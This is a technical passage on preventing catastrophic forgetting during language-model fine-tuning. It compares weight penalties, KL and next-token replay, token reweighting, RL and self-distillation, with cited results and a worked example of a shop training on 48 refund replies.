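| 8 billion, Spanish and English both ways | 1,000 | 66.8 | 55.8 / 65.1 | 87.0 / 87.0 |

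Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept most of the general score while lowering translation quality by at most one point. On the smaller model, for almost every setting of another method, there was an EWC setting that did better on both scores. The best penalty strength was lowest for Amharic, where the model had by far the most to learn.

The 8-billion-weight model nevertheless lost abilities close to the new task. Before fine-tuning, it scored an average of 71.1 at following requests for a formal translation, a particular grammatical gender or a shorter text. Plain fine-tuning on Spanish lowered this to 32.3. With EWC, it fell to 35.3, and estimating the weights' importance from examples of the same requests didn't help (34.8).

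Scholz and colleagues suggest that the weights behind these abilities receive a gradient from the translation data throughout training, and that a fixed penalty can't counteract it. They didn't measure how far individual weights moved, so this is a hypothesis. A selective version of L2-SP preserved these abilities better. It pulls a weight matrix back towards its starting values only when a test on its gradient suggests that the update will increase the loss. It kept 53.3 on the special requests, but only 60.2 on the general tests.

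If the pattern carries over to the shop, EWC would protect arithmetic better than the ability to answer a refund question formally, briefly or in French, because the training most strongly changes how the model responds to customer messages.

### Memory and strength

L2-SP stores one extra number per weight, and EWC stores two. For a model with 8 billion weights in a 16-bit format, this adds 16 gigabytes for L2-SP or 32 for EWC to the memory used in ordinary training. Scholz and colleagues ran EWC and plain fine-tuning on different hardware, so their training times don't show how much EWC slows a run. Estimating each weight's importance also takes time, though *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (2025) reports a method that is 20 times faster than earlier ones.

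Published values of λ are a poor guide because the scale of the Fisher estimates depends on the model and the data, and some programs also divide the penalty by the number of weights. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) sets λ to 0.5 for EWC, while *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tries values from 1,000 to 40,000. The shop would have to search for λ as it does for the learning rate, starting with a range wide enough that the penalty has no effect at one end and too much at the other.

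### When importance estimates mislead

EWC needs some old data before fine-tuning to estimate how important each weight is, but it needs none during the run. Han and colleagues left EWC out of their comparison because the original data was unavailable. Scholz and colleagues instead used 10,000 examples from a public instruction dataset, which worked well for general abilities. When they replaced these with 1,600 examples of the special translation requests, the general score after fine-tuning was 58.1 instead of 65.1. The shop should therefore include French, arithmetic and spreadsheet prompts in the data for its estimate, and it can use the starting model to generate the answers.

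Even with good data, EWC can treat an important weight as unimportant. Some networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. For example, a unit might output w − 1 if the weight w is above 1, and zero otherwise. At w = 0.5 the slope is zero, so EWC gives w zero importance and doesn't penalise changes to it. If fine-tuning moves w to 1.5, the unit switches on and changes the old answers. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied OPT-1.3b, a language model with such units, and found that 19.5% of the units in the layers examined never switched on for 2,048 old tokens. Many newer models use smoother units, whose slopes are small instead of exactly zero.

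A run of 18 small steps is less likely than a long run to cross such thresholds or leave the region where the quadratic formula holds, so EWC may be more accurate for the shop. However, all the tests above used far more data.

### Holding the old outputs fixed

A penalty can apply to the model's outputs instead of its weights. Li and Hoiem introduced this method for image classifiers in 2016 as Learning without Forgetting. The developer adds an output layer for the new labels and records the old output layer's outputs for each new image. Training then fits the new labels while keeping the old layer's outputs on those images close to the recorded ones, so the method doesn't need images from the original training data.

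A language model usually has only one output layer, so the old outputs and the new answers compete for the same probabilities. Suppose the shop's reply uses a token to which the starting model gives a probability of 0.2. The new loss pushes the probability towards 1, while the penalty pulls it back towards 0.2. If the penalty is the forward KL divergence with strength λ, the best compromise is

target = (1 + λ · 0.2) / (1 + λ)

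which is 0.6 for λ = 1. The method amounts to training on softened versions of the same 48 replies. It reduces side effects by making the model learn the replies less fully, and no term in the loss registers what happens to a French sentence or a sum.

Han and colleagues penalised divergence from the starting model on the Korean text, which removed about 96% of the forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning. Scholz and colleagues used a much weaker penalty on the translation examples. Translation quality hardly suffered, but the general score, which was 66.8 before training, rose only from 55.8 without the penalty to 57.8 with it. They point out that such a penalty does not constrain the model's behaviour on other prompts.

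The shop has only 48 customer-service conversations, which give the penalty even less variety of text on which to keep the model's behaviour close to the starting model's. The penalty is far more useful when the developer applies it to old text or to text the starting model generates, as Marek and colleagues do, but that is a form of replay.

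## Replaying old data during fine-tuning

Replay mixes old training text, or text that resembles it, into the fine-tuning run. If the shop replays French answers alongside its 48 refund replies, any damage to the model's ability to produce those answers raises the loss, and later training steps can repair the damage. Of the methods covered so far, replay gives the training program the most direct signal about the abilities the shop wants to keep.

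### The combined loss

Each training step uses some new examples and some replayed ones:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × replay loss

The replay loss, weighted by λ, usually takes one of two forms. Next-token replay trains the model to predict the replayed text, as in pretraining. KL replay also runs the starting model on that text and penalises the trained model's forward KL divergence from the starting model's probabilities at every token.

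If the starting model wrote the replayed text, both forms have the same gradient on average. Take again the question whether 91 is prime, to which the starting model answers "no" with probability 0.9. Suppose fine-tuning has lowered this to 0.6. The gradients with respect to the score behind "no" are

KL replay: 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3

next-token replay, if the text has "no": 0.6 − 1 = −0.4

next-token replay, if the text has "yes": 0.6 − 0 = 0.6

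A training step raises the score when the gradient is negative. The starting model writes "no" nine times out of ten, so the next-token replay gradient averages 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.3, the same as KL replay. But one text in ten has a gradient of 0.6, which lowers the score and is twice the size of KL replay's gradient. KL replay avoids this noise because it uses all of the starting model's probabilities instead of one sampled answer. Marek and colleagues attribute KL replay's better results in their experiments to this difference, which matters most when batches are small.

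On the first step the model hasn't changed yet, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. The penalty can therefore only counteract changes that have already begun, and in the shop's run it has no effect until the second of 18 steps.

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) shows that for small changes in the weights, the KL penalty behaves much like EWC, except that it also accounts for how changes to different weights combine and needs no stored importance values. It protects the model's behavior on text outside the replay data only to the extent that the effect carries over through shared weights.

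### Text from the model itself

A developer without the original pretraining data can have the model generate text that resembles it. Marek and colleagues first tried this on the small transformer that forgot addition when it learned to reverse and sort digits. Before training on each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Adding these samples to the training data stopped the model from forgetting the earlier tasks.

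They then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a strong λ of 10. KL replay led to the least forgetting, and it worked as well with the model's own samples as with real pretraining text. Next-token replay did only slightly worse. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot more of the web text. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot even more. However, the LoRA run used the same learning rate, which is well below the range that Biderman and colleagues found best for LoRA, so LoRA may do better than this comparison suggests.

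An assistant is harder to sample from because instruction tuning usually trains it to write answers, not users' questions, so a developer would need a set of prompts that covers everything the model can do. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text. The model generated documents like those it had seen in pretraining, including a clinical trial report, a passage on Cinderella and some Python code.

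They used these samples while fine-tuning the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. KL replay almost completely prevented forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well when they replaced the samples with text from the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. But next-token replay of the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay.

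Marek and colleagues suggest that predicting the OLMo text forced the model to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text in addition to Verilog. The prime-number example shows how this could happen. If half of the substitute texts say that 91 is prime, the next-token gradient for "no" on the first step averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so training lowers the probability of "no", the correct answer. The KL gradient on that step is zero regardless of who wrote the text. KL replay is therefore the better choice for a developer who replays someone else's text.

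### Replaying answers instead of documents

The Llama result comes from multiple-choice tests, which don't measure whether the model could still write good answers. Shi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three assistants with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 questions and short answers about engineering or biomedical research, for 300 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5. Without replay, scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while the multiple-choice score on MMLU fell by only 0.4.

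The assistants had begun to answer everything as briefly as the answers they were trained on, which averaged about 30 tokens. On instruction-following prompts, their typical answer shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, one assistant wrote a single sentence and capitalized its first word.

Shi and colleagues then added 32 replayed texts to the 32 new examples in each training step, with λ at 0.25, and varied what they replayed. The table's figures are in percentage points, averaged over the three models and two subjects. The average loss covers five general tests and counts any improvement on a test as zero.

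| Replayed text | Form | New-task gain | Average loss on general tests | Loss on instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| The new task's training answers | KL | 14.0 | 20.6 | 43.3 |
| The model's text from a start token | KL | 15.6 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| A public dataset's answers to general instructions | next-token | 15.7 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| The model's answers to the same instructions | next-token | 15.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
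| The model's answers to the same instructions | KL | 15.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The choice of text mattered much more than the form of the loss. Text generated from a start token helped, but it consists of documents, whereas fine-tuning had damaged the way the model answers users. The public dataset's answers were in the right format but not in the model's own style. With this dataset, one model's MMLU score fell by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other.

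The start-token row shares only the sampling method with Marek and colleagues, who used a λ 40 times as large in their mathematics run, so it doesn't refute their results. The 2.4 points in the last row are close to a best case because the replayed instructions covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation, which are much the same abilities that the five tests measured.

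For the shop, these results favour replaying the starting assistant's own answers to ordinary requests. The shop's refund replies are longer than 30 tokens, so fine-tuning on them should push the assistant less strongly towards very short answers, but it could still push it towards a single format.

### Spare capacity and higher learning rates

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no capacity left to store new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A small model trained on a lot of text may already be near this limit.

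In one experiment, small models were fine-tuned on Spanish with KL replay to protect their English. A model that had seen 20 pretraining tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model with 6 million weights that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. In further runs, every model reached a set level of Spanish under a weak KL penalty, but with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily pretrained models did not reach that level within 100 epochs. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay made more difference than size.

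Many current open models have had thousands of pretraining tokens per weight, so the limit could matter in practice, but it is unlikely to matter for 48 replies. If the replies total 25,000 tokens and the starting model's average loss on them is 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, they contain at most about 72,000 bits that the model can't already predict. An assistant with a billion weights can store at least 2 billion bits, so even if it were full, the replies would displace about 0.004% of its contents. This rough estimate suggests that forgetting in the shop's run would come from how the training moves the weights, not from a lack of room.

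Replay also makes higher learning rates usable. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6 million weights until the models reached a fixed loss on Spanish text. With replay, a high learning rate reached that loss much sooner than a low one, with little forgetting. To save time in these runs, the researchers put old and new text in the same batch and computed a single next-token loss.

This could help the shop, whose model may learn too little in 18 steps at a low learning rate. The evidence comes from tiny models that had never had instruction tuning, so it may not apply to an assistant. Still, the learning rate search is worth repeating with replay on, because the best rate without replay may be lower than it needs to be with replay.

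### Two very small datasets

By 2022, developers of image models were using replay when fine-tuning on a handful of examples. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) taught text-to-image models to draw one subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs. They labelled every photograph with a rare word followed by the kind of subject, as in "a [V] dog". Training all the layers gave the best likeness, but the models gradually forgot how to draw other dogs and tended to repeat the poses in the photographs.

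To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and trained on them alongside the photographs, a method they call prior preservation. They weighted the two parts of the loss equally (λ = 1) and trained for about 1,000 iterations, at a learning rate of 1e-5 for Imagen and 5e-6 for Stable Diffusion. The replay loss measures how well the model reconstructs the generated pictures, so it is closer to next-token replay than to KL replay.

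DreamBooth compared Imagen fine-tuned with and without replay on 15 subjects. Replay reduced the unwanted resemblance between the photographed subject and pictures of other members of its class, such as other dogs, from 0.664 to 0.493. Pictures of the subject itself became slightly more varied (0.391 against 0.371) but slightly less faithful (0.684 against 0.712). These figures cover only the subject and its own class, so they don't show whether a model that replayed pictures of dogs could still draw houses.

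A later paper, *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024), reports that generating 1,000 pictures first makes training less efficient, and that on some datasets replaying them visibly worsened the model's pictures of ordinary members of the class. This may be because training a model on its own pictures can reinforce their flaws.

In the closest language example, *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught models an invented verb, "blorked". They filled ten sentence templates, such as "The … has always blorked the …", with every combination of four subjects and four objects, making 160 sentences. All of the sentences were in the active voice, to test whether the models would then accept the verb in the passive.

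At every step, Wilson and Frank added a KL penalty on 100 random sentences from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia and books. They put the fine-tuned model first in the divergence, the reverse of Marek and colleagues' order, but the two orders give nearly the same penalty for small changes. For each type of model, they ran 150 trials with λ between 1 and 5,000 and the learning rate between 1e-9 and 1e-3, then chose the combination with the lowest loss on passive sentences. They therefore selected for learning the verb, not for retention.

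To check for forgetting, they tested each model on 50 sentences with ordinary verbs and excluded any that scored below 75%. The remaining models could therefore still match familiar verbs with suitable nouns, though 50 sentences are too few to detect finer damage. Most of these models accepted the made-up verb "blorked" less readily in the passive than in the active, unless its subjects and objects suggested a common verb such as "drink".

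Wilson and Frank do not describe a comparison run without the penalty. Their study shows that replay is practical with ten templates, but it does not show how much forgetting the replay prevented or whether the penalty also made it harder for the models to extend the verb to new sentences.

### Abilities that the replay leaves out

The shop can't replay examples of everything its assistant can do, so it matters whether replaying some tasks also protects others. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to classify texts at a learning rate of 1e-5. They measured retention on four tasks that were never replayed, covering science, common sense, pronouns and simple mathematics problems. Without replay, average accuracy on these tasks fell by 4.3 points. Replaying a single old task hardly helped, as accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. When the replay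 used questions and answers that the model had generated for four different old tasks, accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The gain on the new task was almost 28 points in every case.

Replaying more of the old tasks also helped when Cho and colleagues trained the same model on 1,024 medical questions. With replay from the better of two pairs of old tasks, the model kept 93.0% of its earlier correct answers on four other tasks that were not replayed. With replay from all four old tasks, it kept 96.0%. When the model itself picked two of the four to replay, after seeing information about the new task, it kept 95.7%, compared with 92.9% for a random pair. Smaller models picked no better than chance.

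Replay probably protected the unreplayed tasks this well because they resembled the replayed ones: both sets tested knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The experiment doesn't show that replaying English arithmetic would protect written French. Shi and colleagues also leave open whether their method preserves safety behaviour or the ability to handle long documents, since their replay data covered neither.

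*Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that monitors the loss on a pool of old text and replays whatever the model seems to be forgetting. If an ability is missing from the pool, the method can neither detect nor prevent its decline. Qwen's pretraining data is unpublished, so the method was tested on Qwen with substitute text. It still reduced forgetting substantially, but the loss on the pool became a less reliable guide to test scores.

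If the old training data exists, a developer can replay all of it. In *RECALL* (2026), robot-control models that trained only on newly collected demonstrations became much worse at tasks they could already do. A model that trained on the old and new data together succeeded in 95.6% of its attempts at those tasks.

Even varied replay doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier capability. In one pilot run, Cho and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion weights generate extra tasks for its own replay. After 80 steps, its score had dropped by 4.5 points on the new task itself and from 78% to 20% on simple mathematics problems. Part of the drop in mathematics was due to format, because the marking program could no longer find a number in many of the answers. The pilot had no comparison with a fixed set of tasks, and the learning rate of 1e-5 may have been too high.

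### When replay slows the new task

Replaying old examples reduces the new examples' influence on each training step. In the run closest in length to the shop's, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions for 16 steps at a learning rate of 1e-6. When they replaced 59 of those questions with old ones, paired with the starting model's own answers, the largest loss on any unreplayed task fell from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on the new task also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5. When they used stored examples with correct answers instead, the gain was 1.0 points and the largest loss was 0.9.

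These differences are a handful of questions on tests of at most 512, averaged over two seeds, so they could easily be due to chance. Their direction is still plausible, because the model saw fewer medical questions. The shop should add replay to its 48 replies without removing any to make room.

Too large a λ has a similar effect. Shi and colleagues tried values of 0.25, 1 and 4 on two models. At 0.25, the average drop in general test scores shrank from 25.1 to 4.7 points for the first model and from 20.3 to 1.4 for the second. At 4, the second model's drop was slightly smaller still, but it lost a quarter of its gain on the new task.

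A moderate amount of replay can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing in web text lowered the loss on the new subject by as much as training on up to 1.87 times as much new data would have. The best share of replay depended on the subject and was lowest for code, and the benefit shrank above that share. They also fine-tuned an assistant with 8 billion weights to use websites, and replaying general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replay helped most when the new material was rare in pretraining. The shop's refund policy is certainly rare, but 48 replies are a far smaller dataset than any they tried.

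### Proportions for 48 replies

With Bethune and colleagues' 1% share, the shop would replay one or two examples in the whole run, so at least 16 of the 18 steps would contain no replay. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a 10% share still preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge, but that would give the shop less than one replayed example per step on average.

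A separate replay batch at every step solves this. The table shows the ratios from the studies above applied to a run of 18 steps with 8 replies per step.

| Precedent | Replayed texts per step | Total in 18 steps | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues' 1% | 0.08 | 1.5 | 1% |
| Marek and colleagues, a quarter of the new batch | 2 | 36 | 20% |
| Shi and colleagues, equal batches | 8 | 144 | 50% |
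| Wilson and Frank, 100 sentences | 100 | 1,800 | 93% |

Equal batches are a sensible starting point, because eight replay texts per step can represent French, arithmetic, formulas and refusals at once, while two can't. The run still takes 18 steps, with eight refund replies in each. If the shop instead mixed both kinds of text into batches of 8, a replay share of ρ would require 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to cover the same replies, or 36 steps at a share of one half.

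With separate batches, λ sets the influence of the replay independently of the number of texts. In a mixed batch with a single average loss, the share itself sets the weight:

(1 − ρ) × new-task loss + ρ × replay loss

Dividing the loss by 1 − ρ, which hardly changes Adam's updates, shows that replaying a share ρ of old data is equivalent to setting λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). A 1% share therefore corresponds to a λ of about 0.01, a 20% share to a λ of 0.25, and a 91% share to Marek and colleagues' λ of 10.

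Values of λ are comparable only if the programs sum or average the replay loss in the same way. Wilson and Frank summed the divergence over every token in their 100 sentences. If those sentences averaged 20 tokens, a λ of 1 on their sum would be equivalent to a λ of 2,000 on the per-token average. For losses averaged over tokens, the shop could try 0.25, 1 and 4, and keep the smallest value that holds the loss of each important ability within its forgetting budget.

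The replay itself takes little compute at this scale. The shop needs 144 prompts, for example 24 each for French, arithmetic, spreadsheet formulas, programming, general conversation and requests that test refusals. The starting model answers each prompt once, which produces about 50,000 tokens at 350 tokens per answer. Shi and colleagues replayed 60 times as many, and their runs on the biomedical data took at most 2.2 hours on one graphics processor.

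KL replay also needs the starting model's probabilities. Keeping a copy of the starting model in memory takes 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights, the same as L2-SP. Saving the probabilities in advance takes about as much disk space, since each of the 50,000 positions has one number for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000. Next-token replay of the same answers needs neither the copy nor the saved probabilities, and in Shi and colleagues' runs it increased forgetting by only 0.7 points.

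The retention tests should use different prompts from the replay data. Otherwise, they will show only that the model kept the answers it was retrained on. The shop also shouldn't replace the model's answers with better ones written by staff. Shi and colleagues replayed the answers without checking whether they were right, because the purpose is to keep the model as it was, and a corrected answer would give it something new to learn.

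## Training on answers close to the model's own

Replay adds text in the model's own words to the training run. A developer can also keep the new examples from pushing the model as hard towards words it would almost never have chosen, for example by giving those words less weight in the loss or by training on answers the model wrote itself.

### How much one improbable token matters

A target token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, ten times as much. The gradient of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. This gives −0.5 and −0.999 for these two tokens, and −0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99.

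Most tokens are of this easy kind. Lin and colleagues found that typical tokens in their medical training answers had probabilities close to 1, even though the models solved few of the problems. Suppose a reply has 290 tokens with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.001. The gradient sizes add up to 2.9 for the easy tokens and 10.0 for the hard ones, so 3% of the tokens supply more than three quarters of the total. Adam doesn't correct this imbalance, because it rescales each weight's gradient only after it has been averaged over all the tokens.

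A model can give a token low probability because it lacks a fact or because the writer has an unusual style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model with one-token answers, that even correct examples can cause forgetting if training also fits their style.

### Giving hard tokens less weight

Lin and colleagues' method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by a weight that shrinks with its probability p:

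TALR weight = p^(1/τ), but never below a small floor

The program calculates the average loss of each answer in the batch and sets τ to the median of these averages. It recomputes the weights at every step, so a token's weight rises if its loss falls faster than τ. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses TALR as a baseline, sets the floor at 0.01.

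Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, object that a low probability can mean two different things. The model may be unsure, with many tokens about equally likely, or it may strongly favour one token that the training answer contradicts. They call the second case a confident conflict. To tell the cases apart, they use entropy, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

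H = −Σ p · ln p

EAFT weight = H over the 20 most probable tokens / ln 20

Suppose the shop allows refunds within 45 days and opens its replies with "Hiya". The starting model expects "30" days with a probability of 0.95, "14" with 0.03, and "45" and "60" with 0.01 each. For the opening, it gives 0.09 to each of 11 other greetings and 0.01 to "Hiya". With τ = 1, the weights are:

| Token in the reply | Probability | Loss | TALR weight | EAFT weight |
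|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for", after "thank you" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| "Hiya" | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| "45" | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

TALR gives almost no weight to either unusual token, while EAFT would train the model on the greeting but give little weight to the refund period. The low EAFT weight on "for" does little harm, since the model already predicts that word.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage from confident conflicts to their large gradients. That can only be part of the reason, because the gradient over all the scores is just a third larger for "45" than for "Hiya". The gradient's direction may matter more, because for "45" it lowers almost only the score of one strongly preferred answer, which the model may also need elsewhere.

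### What the weighting methods achieve

In Lin and colleagues' runs at the damaging learning rate of 5e-6, TALR raised the average score on general tests by 12 points and lowered the medical score by about 2. Lowering the rate to 1e-6 without TALR raised the general average by 31 points, with a similar drop in the medical score. Adding TALR at that lower rate raised the general average by another 2.5 points but lowered the medical score by another 3.3.

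Prashant and colleagues also found that TALR had no advantage over a low learning rate. When they trained Qwen3-4B on Galician, the two methods did about equally well on Galician and on the old tests. On Llama-3-8B, TALR scored 1 point lower than the low learning rate on Galician and lost 2 points more on the old tests.

Diao and colleagues tested EAFT on 19,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by a much larger model. Each table cell gives the mathematics score after training, in per cent, then the average change on three general tests, in points.

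| Starting model | Score before | Ordinary fine-tuning | TALR | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 (−4.6) | 64.4 (−4.9) | 69.3 (−1.0) |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 (−6.0) | 40.0 (−5.1) | 39.4 (−3.9) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 (−3.2) | 59.5 (−4.9) | 65.5 (−1.1) |

The 32-billion-weight model is the best evidence for EAFT, because it learned a lot while forgetting little. Qwen3-4B gained only about a point in mathematics, and most of its forgetting under ordinary fine-tuning came from a single Chinese pronoun test. The comparison also omits ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, which had matched or beaten TALR.

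### Losing the facts along with the forgetting

The hard tokens may be the ones the developer most wants the model to learn. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical answer in which the model assigned a low probability to the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg", which it needs for the calculation. Unlike TALR, *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) gives hard tokens more weight when training a specialist model, because a few of them contain the domain's facts and decisions.

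Diao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they left the lowest-entropy 15% of tokens out of the loss. This prevented forgetting, but the mathematics score ended at 65.6%, lower than before training. They warn that EAFT is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and that it also protects wrong answers the model is confident in.

Weighting can also teach the new task less well than ordinary fine-tuning while losing more earlier capability. DFT, a related method, weights each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant to solve artificial mathematics problems. With DFT, the model solved 52.4% of the problems, and its average on six other tests fell from 57% to 32%. With ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate, it solved 93.0% and averaged 50%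 on the other tests.

With automatic weighting, the shop's assistant could reply politely but give the wrong refund period. Staff could instead mark the tokens that state the shop's policies and keep those at full weight, though none of these studies tested that.

### Reinforcement learning and the nearest correct answer

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on answers it has just written. It writes several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Answers the model would almost never write therefore rarely enter the training data.

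*RL's Razor* argues that RL keeps the model near its starting point because most tasks have many correct solutions, and RL tends towards those that require the smallest change in the model's probabilities. The paper tests this on a small network that first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. For digits, the network only had to tell odd from even, so any even label was correct for an even digit. The researchers then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

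Suppose any even label counts as correct for an image of a 4, and the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 and the odd labels a total of 0.2. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to lower the odd labels to 0 and raise each even label to 0.2. The KL divergence, KL(new ‖ original), is then ln(0.2/0.16) = 0.22. Always answering "0" would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.16) = 1.83.

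RL rewarded any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning used an arbitrary choice of correct labels, such as "0" for all even digits and "1" for all odd ones. Each method had about 500 results, from different settings and points in training. Forward KL, or KL(starting network ‖ fine-tuned network), measured on the digits, predicted forgetting on clothing with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. No measure of weight change had an R² above 0.58. In language models with 3 billion weights, the R² for KL was 0.71.

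The researchers also calculated in advance the correct labels closest to the network's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In this experiment, forgetting depended more on the answers the network learned to give than on the training algorithm.

### A weaker link in another study

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that RL forgets less but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. They trained Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion weights on 10,000 to 13,000 examples of instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. When they trained the largest Llama model on general knowledge, ordinary fine-tuning on a bigger model's answers gained 11.1 points on that task but lost 38.5 points on other tasks. RL gained 14.6 points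 with no loss on the other tasks.

For the two smallest models, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 across 18 combinations of model, task and training method (R² of 0.27 for a straight line). In one pair of runs, the model with the lower forward KL forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9).

Much of the correlation's weakness comes from combining the three tasks. Divergence reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 61 on the other tasks. Within each task, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for the other two. Each correlation uses only six runs, and in every task the two RL runs have both low divergence and little forgetting, which raises the correlation.

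KL on the new task is therefore more useful for comparing runs on the same data than for predicting how much capability a run will lose. It can also miss differences between methods. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of how far a model's answers had drifted and found nearly identical drift in two models that retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

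### Self-distillation

RL needs a reward, and the shop has no program that can score tone. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which one model plays two roles. The student sees only the customer's message. The teacher also sees the example reply, with an instruction to write a reply of its own. Each training step works as follows:

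1. The student writes a reply to the customer's message.
2. At every position in that reply, the student and the teacher each compute probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using a KL divergence as the loss.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, typically by 1–5% of the distance between them.

After generating "You can return it within", the student may assign the highest probability to "30", while the teacher, which has the example in its context, assigns it to "45". The loss is large at that position. At most other positions their predictions nearly match, so the student needs little change.

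The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 42% of tool-use requests correctly without an example and 100% with one. The example also changed the model's outputs less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats with the example in the prompt and 1.26 nats after fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on three tasks. Each cell shows the percentage score on the new task, then the average percentage score on six earlier abilities. Before this training, the model averaged 65.5% on those six.

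| New task | Score before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT was also used to teach a model new facts about natural disasters in 2025. The model trained with SDFT got 89% of direct questions fully right and 98% of questions that required using the facts indirectly, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 80% on both. The teacher's prompt included both the source article and the answer. With the article alone, the score on direct questions was 75%.

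SDFT took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 3 billion weights was too weak a teacher and did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did 7 points better. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text...", which made sense only for the teacher. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this. SDFT also worked poorly for teaching a fundamentally different way of answering, such as writing out reasoning. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that plain SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the full target, which favours learning over retention.

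### Whether on-policy data is what protects

Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *RL's Razor* all attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data. To check whether learning from wrong answers could explain it instead, *RL's Razor* compared four methods on chemistry questions. The two methods that used on-policy answers caused less forgetting than the two that used fixed answers, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from RL, and the balance between gain and forgetting hardly changed, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

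Forgetting also depended on when the model wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues found that training still caused severe forgetting when the starting model wrote the answers once and only the correct ones were kept. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, there was little or no forgetting. A likely reason is that the model changes during training, so answers it wrote before the run become less typical of what it would write.

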